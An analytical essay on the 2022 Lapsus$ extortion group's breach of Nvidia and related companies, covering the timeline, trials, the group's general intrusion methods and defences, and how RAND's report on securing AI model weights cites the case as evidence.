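# The 2022 Lapsus$ breach of Nvidia as a precedent for theft of AI model weights

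## What Lapsus$ took from Nvidia in February 2022

In February 2022 Lapsus$, a loosely organised extortion group that included teenagers, broke into the network of Nvidia, the American company whose graphics chips train and run most large AI models. The group copied source code and employee credentials (passwords, keys, tokens and other secrets that prove a user's identity). It published some of the data online and threatened to publish the rest unless Nvidia changed its products.

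People who study AI security cite the case because they worry about theft of model weights, the numbers, often many billions of them, that an AI model learns in training. Producing weights takes a great deal of computing power and money, but copying them takes very little of either, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's controls. Developers therefore keep the weights of their strongest models secret, and analysts, above all at the research organisation RAND, have tried to work out what sort of attacker could steal them. The Nvidia breach is part of their evidence that attackers with few resources can enter a well-defended technology company. Lapsus$ took code and passwords rather than model weights, so the breach is a precedent by analogy.

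The fullest account of the group is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023). The Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts that examined major cyber incidents, put the known membership at eight to ten people as of April 2022, mainly in the United Kingdom and Brazil and some of them juveniles. It received no evidence of ties to any state. Lapsus$ was unusually open about its activities. On a public Telegram channel with tens of thousands of followers, it announced attacks, advertised for insiders at target companies and held polls on whom to attack next. The group said it wanted only profit, but the Board thought notoriety, amusement and sometimes ideology were just as plausible as motives, and noted that Lapsus$ demanded payments but rarely followed up. KrebsOnSecurity's *Tag Archives*, a security journalist's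 running log, describes leaked private chats in which the group's teenage leader cared far more about stealing and leaking source code than about ransom.

The Board did not try to conclusively attribute particular attacks to Lapsus$, because members moved between it and similar groups. The attribution is more certain for the Nvidia breach because Lapsus$ claimed the theft and leaked the files itself, and a London jury later heard the evidence against two of its members.

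### From the break-in to the deadline

Nvidia became aware of the intrusion on Wednesday 23 February, and Lapsus$ took credit the next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms company data was stolen in cyberattack last week* (2022). Britain's The Telegraph broke the story on Friday, reporting outages in Nvidia's email and developer tools and quoting an insider who called the internal systems "completely compromised". According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA May Have Been Hacked, But By Who And Why?*, the story also cited Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, who said the outages might have come from Nvidia's efforts to contain the damage rather than from the attack. Russia had invaded Ukraine that week, and some early reports suggested a possible connection. Lapsus$ denied any interest in politics, and Nvidia found no evidence of a link.

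Lapsus$ then posted terms that were odd for an extortion group. Besides telling Nvidia to get in touch, it made demands about a feature of Nvidia's gaming cards. Ethereum miners, who earn cryptocurrency by doing large numbers of calculations, had been buying up graphics cards meant for gamers. Nvidia responded with a limiter called Lite Hash Rate, or LHR. *Ransomware with a difference*, by the security writer Paul Ducklin, explains that the card's software halves the speed of any Ethereum calculations it detects. Nvidia hoped this would keep gaming cards for gamers and steer miners towards a separate line of processors.

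Lapsus$ wanted Nvidia to remove the limiter from the whole 30 series of cards. HotHardware's *Hackers Threaten NVIDIA With 1TB Data Leak* reported that the group would "forget about the hw folder", apparently a large folder of hardware files, if Nvidia issued an update that did so. The group was also offering to sell its own tool for defeating the limiter. A free update from Nvidia would have made that tool worthless, so the two offers conflicted, which does not suggest much planning.

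On Tuesday 1 March, Nvidia confirmed the theft, and Lapsus$ posted download links to what it called the first part of the data. Late that evening the group made a second demand on Telegram, quoted in IT Pro's *Nvidia confirms data breach as hackers make additional demands* (2022), that Nvidia make its drivers for Windows, macOS and Linux open source "from now on and forever". A driver is the software through which an operating system controls hardware, and making it open source means publishing the code under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. Lapsus$ threatened to release its files on Nvidia's recent and future chips if the company did not comply. PC Gamer's *Nvidia hackers leak employee credentials* reported that the deadline was Friday 4 March and that Nvidia had refused to remove the limiter.

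### What Nvidia confirmed and what only the group claimed

Nvidia said in a statement on 1 March that the attacker had taken "employee credentials and some Nvidia proprietary information" and had begun to leak the material. The company expected no disruption to its business. It had no evidence of ransomware, which is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays, although much of the press was already calling the breach a ransomware attack.

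Later that month Nvidia gave investors more detail in its *Form 10-K* (2022), the annual report that American law requires of listed companies. The filing explicitly lists source code among the stolen material. Nvidia described the intruders as independent criminals without government or political ties. They had obtained network credentials and then, "through deception", got past the second proof of identity that Nvidia's logins required. The company had since replaced every network credential, hardened the network, analysed what the thieves took and notified law enforcement. A company can face legal action for false statements in such a filing, so this account is the firmest evidence there is about the theft. It gives no figure for the volume of data and does not mention chip designs.

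The best-known figure for the theft, one terabyte (about a thousand gigabytes), comes from Lapsus$. The Star's *Teen who leaked ‘Grand Theft Auto VI’ as part of Lapsus$ gang* (2023) still reported "as much as one terabyte" at the time of the sentencing. Outsiders could examine only a small part of what the group claimed to have. HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware* put the leak at 20 gigabytes, a fiftieth of the claimed total.

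That fiftieth was real. It held the source code of DLSS (deep learning super sampling), Nvidia's technique for using AI to raise a game's frame rate while keeping the picture sharp. According to PC Gamer, the group also took credit for leaking details of six supposed unannounced graphics processors. Lapsus$ said the first part contained enough material on the mining limiter for "any developer with a good brain" to build a bypass. The group also claimed to hold "schematics, driver, firmware" for the chips themselves. That may well be true, since the group plainly had deep access, but Nvidia has confirmed only source code and unspecified proprietary information.

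The claim that Nvidia hacked Lapsus$ in return has even less support. Lapsus$ said the company had broken into its machines and encrypted the stolen data with ransomware, but that this had no effect because the group had kept a backup. SiliconANGLE called this unproven. The only source was Lapsus$ itself, an extortion group that wanted to entertain its audience, and Nvidia's account to investors of its response mentions no such attack.

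The chip files that Lapsus$ threatened to release after 4 March seem never to have come out. HotHardware's figure of 20 gigabytes dates from after criminals had begun to misuse the leaked material, and Nvidia wrote that the thieves had leaked "some" of what they took in an annual report that gives its share count as of 11 March. By the end of March, the group's most active members were under arrest. This evidence does not rule out a private sale or a copy that the police did not find.

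### Seventy thousand passwords

The leak also contained email addresses and password hashes for 71,300 accounts, according to *NVIDIA Data Breach* (2022), an entry in Have I Been Pwned, a public service that lets people check whether their details have leaked.

A password hash is the output of a mathematical function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. A system stores the hash instead of the password, then hashes whatever the user types at the next login and compares the two. A thief who steals the hashes does not have the passwords, but can guess them by hashing dictionary words, common names followed by a year, and passwords from older leaks, then looking for matches. The hashes from Nvidia were NTLM hashes, an old Microsoft design that is especially vulnerable to this kind of guessing. NTLM is so fast to compute that one graphics card can try billions of guesses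 a second, and it mixes in no random data for each user, so the thief can check each guess against all 70,000 accounts at once. Many of the passwords were cracked and circulated among hackers.

Nvidia had 22,473 employees on 30 January 2022, so the several headlines that described the 71,300 accounts as 71,000 employees were wrong. PC Gamer, using an older headcount of 18,100, supposed that the list included former staff, but they can hardly account for the whole gap. Nvidia reported a turnover of 4.9 per cent for the year, or roughly 1,100 leavers. At that rate, the missing 49,000 would take more than forty years to accumulate, and the company was 28 years old and had been much smaller for most of that time. Contractors, shared mailboxes and accounts used by programs probably make up much of the remainder, as they do in most corporate directories.

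Nvidia replaced all its network credentials, so the cracked passwords could no longer be used to get back into its network. Anyone who had used the same password elsewhere was still at risk.

### Certificates that outlived the breach

Two code-signing certificates in the leak led to harm for people with no connection to Nvidia. Software companies use these certificates to digitally sign their programs. The signature identifies a program's publisher to a computer and, as ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware* (2022) explained, gives cryptographic assurance that nobody has altered the program since it was signed. A criminal who signs malware with Nvidia's certificate can pass it off as Nvidia's work.

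Criminals used the stolen certificates to sign malware within days. Both certificates had already expired, but Windows would still install drivers signed with them. Alexis Vanden Eijnde, a consultant at the security firm Prism Infosec, made this point in IT Pro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* (2022). He expected Microsoft to add the certificates to its revocation list, after which Windows would refuse to load such drivers. Revocation followed, and Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* describes a malicious driver, one version of which was signed with the "now-revoked" Nvidia certificate.

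Malware bearing the leaked signature was still turning up four years later. MalwareBazaar, a public database of malware samples, keeps a detection rule for programs that bear the signature and date from after 1 March 2022. The first match was on 7 March 2022 and the latest on 19 March 2026, with 45 sightings in all. That is a small number, but the database holds only what researchers submit, so the true total is presumably higher. Nvidia could replace its passwords centrally, but it had no such control over the many Windows machines that accepted its signature.

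### Arrests, verdicts and sentences

Information Age's *Teenagers charged over hacking spree* reports that British police first arrested two of the group's members over an earlier attack on the telecoms companies BT and EE. They were Arion Kurtaj, from Oxford, and a younger boy whom the press may not name. Judging by their ages at trial, Kurtaj was 16 or 17 at the time of the Nvidia theft and the other boy was 15 or 16. The City of London Police charged Kurtaj in April and September 2022. In between, he kept hacking while on bail, and his targets included Rockstar Games, the maker of Grand Theft Auto.

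The trial at Southwark Crown Court in London ended on 23 August 2023. LBC's *Jury finds teenager responsible for computer hacking spree* (2023) reported the prosecution's allegation that the two defendants had hacked Nvidia and then threatened to release its intellectual property online unless it paid. The $4 million ransom demand that some accounts link to Nvidia was part of the BT and EE case, and prosecutors dated it to 1 August 2021.

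The jury found unanimously that Kurtaj had carried out all twelve alleged offences: six of unauthorised acts to impair a computer, three of blackmail, two of fraud and one of failing to give police the password to his phone. Psychiatrists had judged him unfit to stand trial, so the jurors decided only whether he had done these things, not whether he had criminal intent. Bloomberg Law's headline *Teenagers Convicted of Uber and Nvidia Lapsus$ UK Hacks* (2023) was therefore slightly inaccurate about Kurtaj. The jury convicted the younger defendant on one count each of fraud, blackmail and unauthorised impairment of a computer. It acquitted him of two counts relating to BT, and he had already pleaded guilty to one fraud and one computer offence.

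Both were sentenced at Guildford Crown Court on 21 December 2023. Kurtaj received a hospital order without a time limit, so he will stay in a secure hospital until doctors no longer consider him a danger. The younger boy received a youth rehabilitation order with 18 months of supervision. The BBC's *Lapsus$: GTA 6 hacker handed indefinite hospital order* reports that he was also banned from using virtual private networks, which disguise where a user is connecting from. The BBC put the cost of the gang's attacks on Nvidia, Uber, Rockstar and other technology companies at nearly $10 million. No company has publicly admitted paying the group, and at the time of sentencing investigators thought other members were still at large.

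## How Lapsus$ got into Nvidia, Microsoft, Okta and Samsung

Lapsus$ usually got into a company by logging in as someone who worked for it. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the group and others like it bought or stole real credentials, talked staff into helping them, and then explored the network with widely available tools. Some attackers exploited software flaws, but all the ones the Board learned of were well known and already had patches. The Board found no use of novel zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker does not yet know of or has not yet fixed.

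The Board drew on nearly 40 organisations and individuals and about 130 public sources, but it had less evidence from victims than those numbers suggest. Of the twelve targeted organisations it contacted, six took part, four declined and two never replied. It kept all twelve anonymous. It also did not separate Lapsus$ from similar groups, so a method described in its review may not have been used against Nvidia. The Board could have missed a zero-day, especially since half of the targeted organisations did not take part, but the attackers plainly had little need of one.

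### From a stolen login to a public leak

The attackers first needed a working login. Criminals called initial access brokers sell logins, and infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords from infected computers, supply this market. According to the Board, an attacker with little skill could start this way for a few thousand dollars, even against a well-defended company. Microsoft was already tracking Lapsus$ when it became a victim itself. It saw the group use an infostealer, buy credentials on criminal forums and search public code repositories for passwords that programmers had left there (Microsoft, 2022).

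The group bought or stole session tokens, among other things. A website gives the browser a token, often as a cookie, to show that the user has already logged in, so a thief with a copy may not need the password or have to pass any further check. NCC Group, a security firm that had seen some of the breaches, wrote in *LAPSUS$ recent techniques, tactics and procedures* that stolen cookies were probably the main way in.

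A password was often not enough, because many targets used multifactor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity. This is often a code sent by text message or phone call, which the Board ranked as the weakest kind of MFA. Lapsus$ got these codes by SIM swapping, which meant having the victim's phone number moved to its own SIM card so that it received the victim's calls and messages. To do this, the group hijacked the accounts of phone company staff and contractors and used the tools with which the companies move a customer's number to a new SIM. It obtained some of the personal details it needed by sending forged emergency requests in the name of the police. It also tried to take over the phone accounts of FBI and Defense Department personnel, but extra protections on those accounts stopped it.

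Other companies used an app that asks the employee to approve each login with a tap. Attackers who already had the password sent one request after another, sometimes late at night, until the employee gave in.

Much of this was social engineering, or deceiving or persuading people into giving an attacker access. Microsoft said Lapsus$ studied a company's staff, teams and help desk, then had a native English speaker phone the help desk and ask for a new password for an account with broad access. The caller could answer security questions such as a mother's maiden name. Many companies outsource their help desks, so the person taking the call may never have met the employee being impersonated.

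Lapsus$ also reached its targets through outsourcing firms. Staff at these firms hold logins to many clients' systems, and the firms' defences are sometimes weaker than the clients' own. Some companies the Board spoke to had never included these firms in their risk planning.

Once inside, the attackers looked for an account with wider access, and sometimes found its password written down. The Board's examples include keys to cloud systems in the workplace chat service Slack and, from a press report on the Okta breach, administrators' passwords in a spreadsheet. One security company estimated that 40 to 60 per cent of Lapsus$'s compromises involved exploiting Active Directory, the Microsoft software that many companies use to manage accounts and permissions.

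The attackers then copied what they could, favouring source code. Leaked chats reviewed by KrebsOnSecurity show that Lapsus$ broke into the phone company T-Mobile several times in March 2022 and took source code. The Board described some of the thefts as "smash-and-grab" raids, in which the attackers moved so fast that they missed more valuable data.

Lapsus$ then tried to extort its victims, often in public. It joined their internal crisis discussions to learn how they were responding, and once took over a shared screen and deleted computing resources while the victim watched. The FBI told the Board that it had found no evidence that any victim paid a ransom, but a security company said some had.

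### Offers to insiders

Lapsus$ openly offered to pay employees for access. On 10 March 2022, soon after the Nvidia and Samsung leaks, it advertised on Telegram for insiders at telecoms, software, gaming, call centre and server hosting companies. Rapid7's *Cybercriminals' Recruiting Effort Highlights Need for Proper User Access Controls* (2022) reported that the group wanted people who could let it into corporate networks through the remote connections that staff use from home. The Board found that Lapsus$ had offered up to $20,000 a week for access to telecoms providers so that it could carry out SIM swaps. The Board also heard of some phone shop staff who had taken $500 to $1,000 to perform swaps.

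Lapsus$ advertised for insiders, and Microsoft found cases in which the group had got in through recruited employees of the target or its suppliers. The group paid them to hand over a password and approve the MFA request, or to install software that let it control a work computer. Microsoft did not name the companies, and neither it nor the Board links a paid insider to any of the four breaches described below.

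### Nvidia

No reliable source establishes how Lapsus$ first got into Nvidia. Nvidia told investors only that the attack involved network credentials and deception. Prosecutors claimed that the two defendants seized control of two contractors' accounts, according to The Star's *Two teens accused of masterminding hacks on 'Grand Theft Auto' and Uber* (2023). A Bloomberg account of the trial, carried by Insurance Journal (2023), dates the attack to 15 February, eight days before Nvidia became aware of it.

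The jury also saw Telegram chats in which the group told a hired caller to pose as an employee and try to get login details from Nvidia's help desk, according to Western Balkans University's *The 17-year-old Albanian wants 4 million USD after the hacking he did*. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nvidia Admits Hackers Stole Employee and Internal Data*, Lapsus$ said it had used Nvidia's system for managing employees' devices to reach an employee VPN, the encrypted connection through which staff enter the company network from outside.

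Together, these reports indicate that the group took over contractors' accounts, deceived someone to get past MFA and connected as an employee would. They do not show where the contractors' passwords came from or whether the call to the help desk worked. An infostealer, a purchase from a broker or a bribe would fit the evidence equally well.

The sources also differ on how much of the stolen data Lapsus$ published. HotHardware reported 20 gigabytes in March 2022, Insurance Journal gives 80, and the Board gives about 150 in an entry recognisably about Nvidia.

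### Microsoft and Samsung

In March 2022 Lapsus$ released about 37 gigabytes of what it said was Microsoft source code, from more than 250 projects. Microsoft said the same week that it had found one compromised account with limited access, and that no customer code or data was involved. It did not say how much was stolen or how the group took over the account, except to say that the tactics matched those in its general description of Lapsus$.

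Microsoft was already investigating the account when Lapsus$ announced the break-in. The announcement made the company speed up, and its security team interrupted the intruders mid-operation. Lapsus$ would probably have taken more data if it had not publicized the break-in so early. Microsoft played down the value of what the group had seen, saying that it does not rely on the secrecy of its code for security.

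On 7 March 2022, Samsung confirmed a breach involving "some source code relating to the operation of Galaxy devices", as quoted in Security Systems News' *Samsung announces data breach, source code access for Galaxy devices* (2022). Samsung said the breach did not include personal information about customers or employees, and it did not name the attacker.

Lapsus$ had by then released 190 gigabytes and claimed much more than Samsung admitted. The group's list, reported in SiliconANGLE's *Source code stolen in Samsung data breach* (2022), included the algorithms for unlocking a phone by fingerprint or face, the phone's startup code, and confidential code from the chip designer Qualcomm. Samsung's statement neither confirms nor contradicts that list, since "some source code" could cover nearly all of it. The Board records the size of the release but not how the group got in, so the Samsung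 case is evidence of what Lapsus$ could reach but provides very little evidence of its methods.

### Okta

The Okta intrusion came first, in January 2022, but it did not become public until March. Okta provides login systems to roughly 15,000 organisations, so its customers had reason to fear that an intruder could also get into their networks. Lapsus$ got in through Sitel, an outsourcing firm that supplied some of Okta's customer support staff.

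According to Okta's March timeline (2022), its security team received an alert late on 20 January that someone had tried to add a password to a Sitel support engineer's Okta account from a new location. The engineer did not accept the MFA request, so the attempt failed, and Okta suspended the account 70 minutes after the alert. But the intruder also gained remote control of the engineer's computer, which was logged in to Okta. The company compared this to a stranger sitting down at a computer left unattended in a coffee shop.

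On 21 January, Okta told Sitel what it had seen, and Sitel brought in a forensic firm. The firm's report is dated 10 March, and Okta received a summary a week later. On 22 March, Lapsus$ posted screenshots from the engineer's computer. Okta's first response that day described an "unsuccessful attempt" on the engineer's account and said that nobody had breached its service.

The forensic evidence suggested that the intruder had been in Sitel's systems for five days, from 16 to 21 January. Okta then went through more than 125,000 log entries and found that Sitel employees had opened the account areas, or tenants, of 366 customers during those days, about 2.5 per cent of Okta's customer base. Most of these visits were presumably ordinary support work, so 366 was an upper limit on the number of customers affected.

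The final investigation, which Okta published in April, reduced the number of affected customers to two. A second forensic firm, hired by Okta, found that the intruder controlled a single workstation for 25 consecutive minutes on 21 January. In that time the intruder opened two customers' tenants and viewed some information in Slack and Jira, a program for tracking tasks. The intruder did not manage to change any settings, reset passwords or MFA, or impersonate a customer.

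Okta had an interest in reporting a low number, but it gave the forensic report to all the customers it first thought were affected, along with the logs for their own tenants, so they could check much of the report themselves. The low number is also plausible because support engineers could not create or delete users, download customer databases or open Okta's source code.

The Board thought the real targets were Okta's customers. If so, the attackers used the outsourcing firm, Sitel, to get to Okta, and meant to use Okta to get to its customers. Okta ended its contract with Sitel and took over management of all contractors' devices that connect to its support tools.

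### What stopped the group

The Board found that companies with several mature layers of defence either repelled attackers like Lapsus$ or recovered quickly. The type of MFA also mattered a good deal. Codes from an app or a small physical token held up better than texts and calls because a SIM swap does not redirect them. An attacker can still trick an employee into typing one into a fake website, though. Some companies improved their approval apps by making employees enter a number shown on the login screen, which is harder to do by reflex than tapping a button. FIDO2 hardware keys proved the most resilient, because they check which website is requesting the login before they respond, so a fake site gets nothing it can use.

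Detecting suspicious account activity quickly also helped, as did incident response plans that staff had practised. Companies that had set up a separate communication channel in advance could discuss the attack without Lapsus$ listening in. Expensive software for protecting individual computers did little against social engineering, and the Board concluded that advanced products could not replace basic precautions such as installing updates.

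These findings are sensible but rest on few cases. The Board does not say how many attacks failed, so nobody can calculate a success rate from its review. Companies that had defended themselves well may also have been more willing to talk to it.

The early arrests had little effect. Western Balkans University dates the first arrests of Kurtaj and the younger defendant to 22 January 2022, about three weeks before the attack on Nvidia. Police had released both under investigation. On 24 March the City of London Police announced seven arrests, but five days later Lapsus$ declared itself "back from vacation" and posted more stolen data. Kurtaj broke into Rockstar's systems that September from a budget hotel where, Insurance Journal reports, police had lodged him for his own safety. They arrested him there on 22 September, and Brazilian police arrested another suspected member in October.

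The FBI saw no Lapsus$ activity after that September and thought the arrests were the likely reason. The Board was more cautious, because members might have joined other groups or adopted a new name.

Kurtaj has since left hospital. Doctors judged him fit to plead after two years of treatment, and Red Lion Chambers' *RLC instructed to defend in major cybercrime case* (2026) announced a new trial for November 2026 on allegations involving Nvidia and other companies. He pleaded guilty that month to hacking Rockstar, Uber, Revolut and BT/EE, according to Hindustan Times' *Arion Kurtaj, GTA 6 hacker, pleads guilty to cyberattacks on Rockstar Games* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Gta 6 Hacker Arion Kurtaj Walks Free Despite Seven-Year Jail Sentence* (2026) reported that he was released on licence on 23 November, presumably because he had spent more than four years in detention.

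## How RAND and others use the breach as evidence

In its 2023 report on Lapsus$, the Cyber Safety Review Board asked how companies could expect to withstand "well-resourced cybercrime syndicates and nation-state actors" if a loose group that included several juveniles had broken in so easily. The report was about corporate security in general, not AI. In a foreword, the Board's chair and deputy chair compared the case to *WarGames*, a 1983 film in which a schoolboy hacks into the US Department of Defense over a phone line. They thought little had changed in forty years except that curious teenagers now have access to a worldwide criminal market.

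The argument is that a foreign intelligence service can do whatever a teenager with a bought password and a phone can do, and much more. This is sound with respect to tools, since Lapsus$ relied on methods that were for sale or widely known. The argument is less sound with respect to motive, because Lapsus$ did not mind being noticed. It could pester employees with login requests, intrude on crisis calls and take whatever was easiest to reach. A spy service that wanted to steal one particular file without being noticed would have to give up much of that. It presumably has quieter methods, but the Lapsus$ cases are not evidence for them.

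### How RAND built its list of attacks

RAND (2024) applied this kind of evidence to AI in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by Sella Nevo and five co-authors on how attackers might steal the weights of the most advanced models and what it would take to stop them. The team interviewed 32 experts: 14 senior staff at leading AI companies (eight of them in security), six government specialists, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at leading AI organisations, and two insider-threat experts.

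The team used the interviews and the published literature to compile 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. They range from guessing passwords to taking over the building by military force. For each vector, RAND looked for a real attack in which it had worked. When RAND found none, it could still keep the vector if most of the experts who commented thought such attacks were likely to emerge, or if several knew of cases that were not public.

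The report therefore cites each breach only to show that a method has worked against a real organisation. One good example is enough for that, and more would add little.

RAND then asked the experts how likely different kinds of attackers were to succeed with each vector. It showed them draft scores, collected objections and held workshops where they could argue in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. The published scores are a rough "center of mass" of their opinions rather than a calculated average.

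RAND also used known attacks to rule out expert opinions. For example, if an expert said that criminals could not use a method that several criminal groups had used, RAND disregarded that opinion. A breach like Nvidia's could therefore be grounds for rejecting a claim that such an attack was infeasible, but not for deciding whether its chance of success was 30 or 70 per cent.

### Four mentions of Lapsus$

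The report mentions Lapsus$ in four places. One is in the main text, where RAND argues that even organisations that invest heavily in security suffer severe breaches. Its examples are US intelligence agencies, the Iranian nuclear programme, US nuclear power plants, Google and Microsoft. RAND attributes the Microsoft breach to Lapsus$ only in the footnote.

The Microsoft breach is probably the weakest example on the list. Microsoft said that Lapsus$ had taken over one account with limited access, and the news headline in RAND's footnote includes the word "Limited". Microsoft did lose source code, but calling the breach "severe" overstates it. RAND's appendix includes a better Microsoft example, an attack known as Storm-0558. Intruders obtained a cryptographic key, used it to forge proof that they had logged in, and got into the accounts of dozens of organisations.

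The other three mentions are in Appendix A, where RAND describes each vector and lists examples. Under social engineering, RAND writes that Lapsus$, "at least some of whom are teenagers", used SIM swapping, spearphishing (fraudulent messages tailored to a particular person or organisation) and similar methods to get sensitive information from Microsoft, Nvidia, Okta, Samsung and many other companies.

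That sentence is all RAND says about the Nvidia breach, in a report with hundreds of examples. It gives no date and no details of what the group took or how it got in. The footnote cites a news story about the London convictions and a general explainer on SIM swapping.

RAND's sentence is broadly fair to the Nvidia case. Nvidia confirmed in a filing that the attackers used stolen credentials and deception, although no public evidence shows that they used spearphishing or a SIM swap. For Samsung, however, there is no reliable public account of how the group got in, and RAND seems to have inferred the method from the group's usual habits.

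The same list includes the 2022 breaches of Uber and Rockstar Games, which RAND attributes to a single unnamed attacker. Arion Kurtaj of Lapsus$ carried out both. Three of RAND's eight examples of targeted social engineering therefore come from one small group, which makes them weaker evidence that many attackers could do the same.

RAND mentions Lapsus$ again in a passage on guessing passwords. It notes that MFA stops simple guessing but that creative attackers, including Lapsus$ and the SolarWinds hackers, have overcome some versions of it. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders hid a backdoor in a software company's updates, which 18,000 organisations downloaded. In a podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024), Nevo attributed the attack to a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service. RAND's examples of attackers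 who beat MFA therefore include both teenagers and state-sponsored hackers. The Nvidia case supports RAND's point better than any other in the report, because Nvidia told its investors, in a filing RAND does not cite, that the intruders had got past its second login check.

RAND's remaining mention of Lapsus$, in a list of attacks through suppliers, overstates the scale of the Okta breach. RAND writes that the breach enabled Lapsus$ "to access 366 companies", citing a TechCrunch story from 23 March 2022, when Okta estimated that at most 366 customers were affected. Okta published a final count of two customers the next month, about two years before RAND's report.

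The example still supports RAND's point, since even two customers prove that the method works. But anyone who takes the number at face value will believe that a group of teenagers got into hundreds of companies at once.

RAND's examples of bribery are a Cuban spy in US intelligence, the FBI traitor Robert Hanssen and two Navy sailors accused of passing military information to China. RAND does not cite Lapsus$ as one, although the group advertised openly for insiders. Lapsus$ is also absent from Appendix B, where RAND sets out protective measures in detail.

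### What RAND's scores measure

RAND sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity (OC), according to the people, time and money behind a single operation. OC1 is an amateur attempt by one person with limited professional skill, who spends several days and up to $1,000. OC2 is the work of one broadly capable person, who spends several weeks and up to $10,000 and already has some hacking infrastructure. OC3 is equivalent to the work of ten experienced professionals with existing major infrastructure, who spend several months and up to $1 million.

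RAND also counts insiders as OC3 because it thinks robust protection against a rogue employee costs about as much as protection against a crime syndicate. OC4 and OC5 are mainly state operations, with budgets of up to $10 million and $1 billion respectively.

RAND scores every vector from 1 to 5 for each class. A score of 1 means up to a 20 per cent chance of success, 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 per cent. The table gives the scores for the vectors closest to what Lapsus$ did, with zero-days for comparison.

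| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Using exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Expanding access once inside | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Exploiting flaws that already have a patch | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Attacking services and equipment the target uses | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Attacking vendors with access to the target's information | 1 | 1 | 2 |
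| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 |

For social engineering, RAND puts the chance of success at 40 to 60 per cent for an amateur, 60 to 80 per cent for a capable individual and more than 80 per cent for a syndicate. The amateur's range corresponds to a score of 3, the highest RAND gives an amateur for any vector. Roughly even odds are plausible for someone with $1,000, since RAND cites a phishing service that can get around MFA and rents for $400 a month.

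These odds are for attacks on an average technology company with the defences of security level 1 (SL1). SL1 is the lowest of five levels that RAND defines to match the five classes of attacker. An SL1 company uses MFA, but usually with text messages or an app, and Lapsus$ was good at getting past both. Nvidia and Microsoft are not average companies, so the scores do not estimate an attacker's chances against them.

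The scores also represent the most capable attacker in each class, which raises them. They describe what was feasible in 2024, and RAND marked social engineering as an attack that could change very rapidly. Language models were already automating tailored phishing then and have become much better since, so the score for amateurs is probably too low today.

### Why a list of victims says little about the odds

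Each score applies to one operation. RAND points out that if many attackers try, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher. Suppose five amateurs each make one independent attempt at social engineering, with a 40 per cent chance of success. The chance that all five fail is 0.6 to the fifth power, or about 8 per cent, so the chance of at least one success is about 92 per cent. If each attempt has a 60 per cent chance of success, that figure rises to about 99 per cent.

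A list of famous victims does not show how often Lapsus$ succeeded, because it leaves out failed attempts. Four successes, against Nvidia, Microsoft, Okta and Samsung, would be a success rate of 80 per cent if the group had tried five companies, but only 10 per cent if it had tried forty. Even at 10 per cent, a group that makes forty independent attempts has a better than 98 per cent chance of breaching at least one target.

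The number of attempts is unknown. The Board wrote that Lapsus$ attacked dozens of well-known companies and government agencies, and that some attacks failed. But the Board chose which victims to approach based on what they had already disclosed publicly, and a company that stops an attack has little reason to announce it. RAND's examples are skewed even further towards successful attacks, because RAND was looking for attacks that had worked.

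Attempts on the same company are also unlikely to be independent. If every employee logs in with a hardware key, a fake login page will fail every time. In the extreme case, where all five amateurs succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds stays at 40 to 60 per cent however many try. An AI developer assessing its own risk has to look mainly at its own defences.

### Why success does not mean theft

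RAND counts an attack as a success if it directly helps the attacker steal the weights, even if most of the work remains and requires several other methods. Its example is a software flaw that lets an attacker run code on a company device. The attack succeeds if this brings the attacker closer to the weights, and fails if the device has no useful permissions and provides no path toward them.

By this standard, an attack probably counts as a success once a help desk worker resets an engineer's password for an impostor, even though the impostor may still be far from getting the weights. So the score of 5 for syndicates does not mean that they would steal the weights more than four times out of five.

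RAND gives no probability for a complete theft, and one can't be estimated by multiplying its scores for each step. The scores already take into account whether the attacker can carry out the earlier steps that a method depends on, so multiplying them would count some of the difficulty twice.

### Which class Lapsus$ belongs to

RAND does not assign Lapsus$ to a class, and the class affects what the group's attacks show. If they were OC1 or OC2, they show that one person with at most $10,000 might get into some of the richest technology companies in the world. If they were OC3, they show that a crime syndicate can do so, which few people doubted. The class also affects how much protection the breach justifies, since RAND designed SL2 to stop OC2 attacks and SL3 to stop OC3 attacks.

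The members' ages suggest that Lapsus$ belonged to a low class of attacker. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo's examples of OC1 attackers included 15-year-olds who download ready-made scripts. He recalled a 15-year-old who hacked the Department of Defense in 1999, but thought it quite unlikely that a teenager could do that alone today. According to Nevo, capable companies can usually detect and stop attackers in the two lowest classes. If he is right and Lapsus$ was in one of those classes, its success against so many famous companies was exceptional.

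But Lapsus$ had eight to ten known members, close to the ten people in RAND's definition of OC3, and it stayed active for months. The Board found that some attacks by Lapsus$ and similar groups showed close knowledge of how the target's business and engineers worked. Lapsus$ also offered insiders at telecoms companies up to $20,000 a week. If it had the money, one week at the top rate would have cost twice the entire budget of an OC2 operation.

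On the other hand, Lapsus$ was not much like the ten experienced professionals RAND uses to describe OC3 attackers. Its members mostly used other people's tools, and the Cyber Safety Review Board saw no novel zero-days in their attacks. RAND thinks the best OC3 attackers have a 60 to 80 per cent chance of finding and exploiting such vulnerabilities.

RAND's classes describe operations rather than groups, so different Lapsus$ attacks can fall into different classes. OC2 includes "capable hacker groups when executing untargeted or lower-priority attacks", which fits a group that held polls on its next victim and moved on quickly. The Nvidia operation took more effort. If the trial reports are right, it involved two hijacked contractor accounts, a hired caller and about a week inside the network before Nvidia noticed. It probably belongs near the top of OC2 or the bottom of OC3, but nobody outside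 the group knows what it spent.

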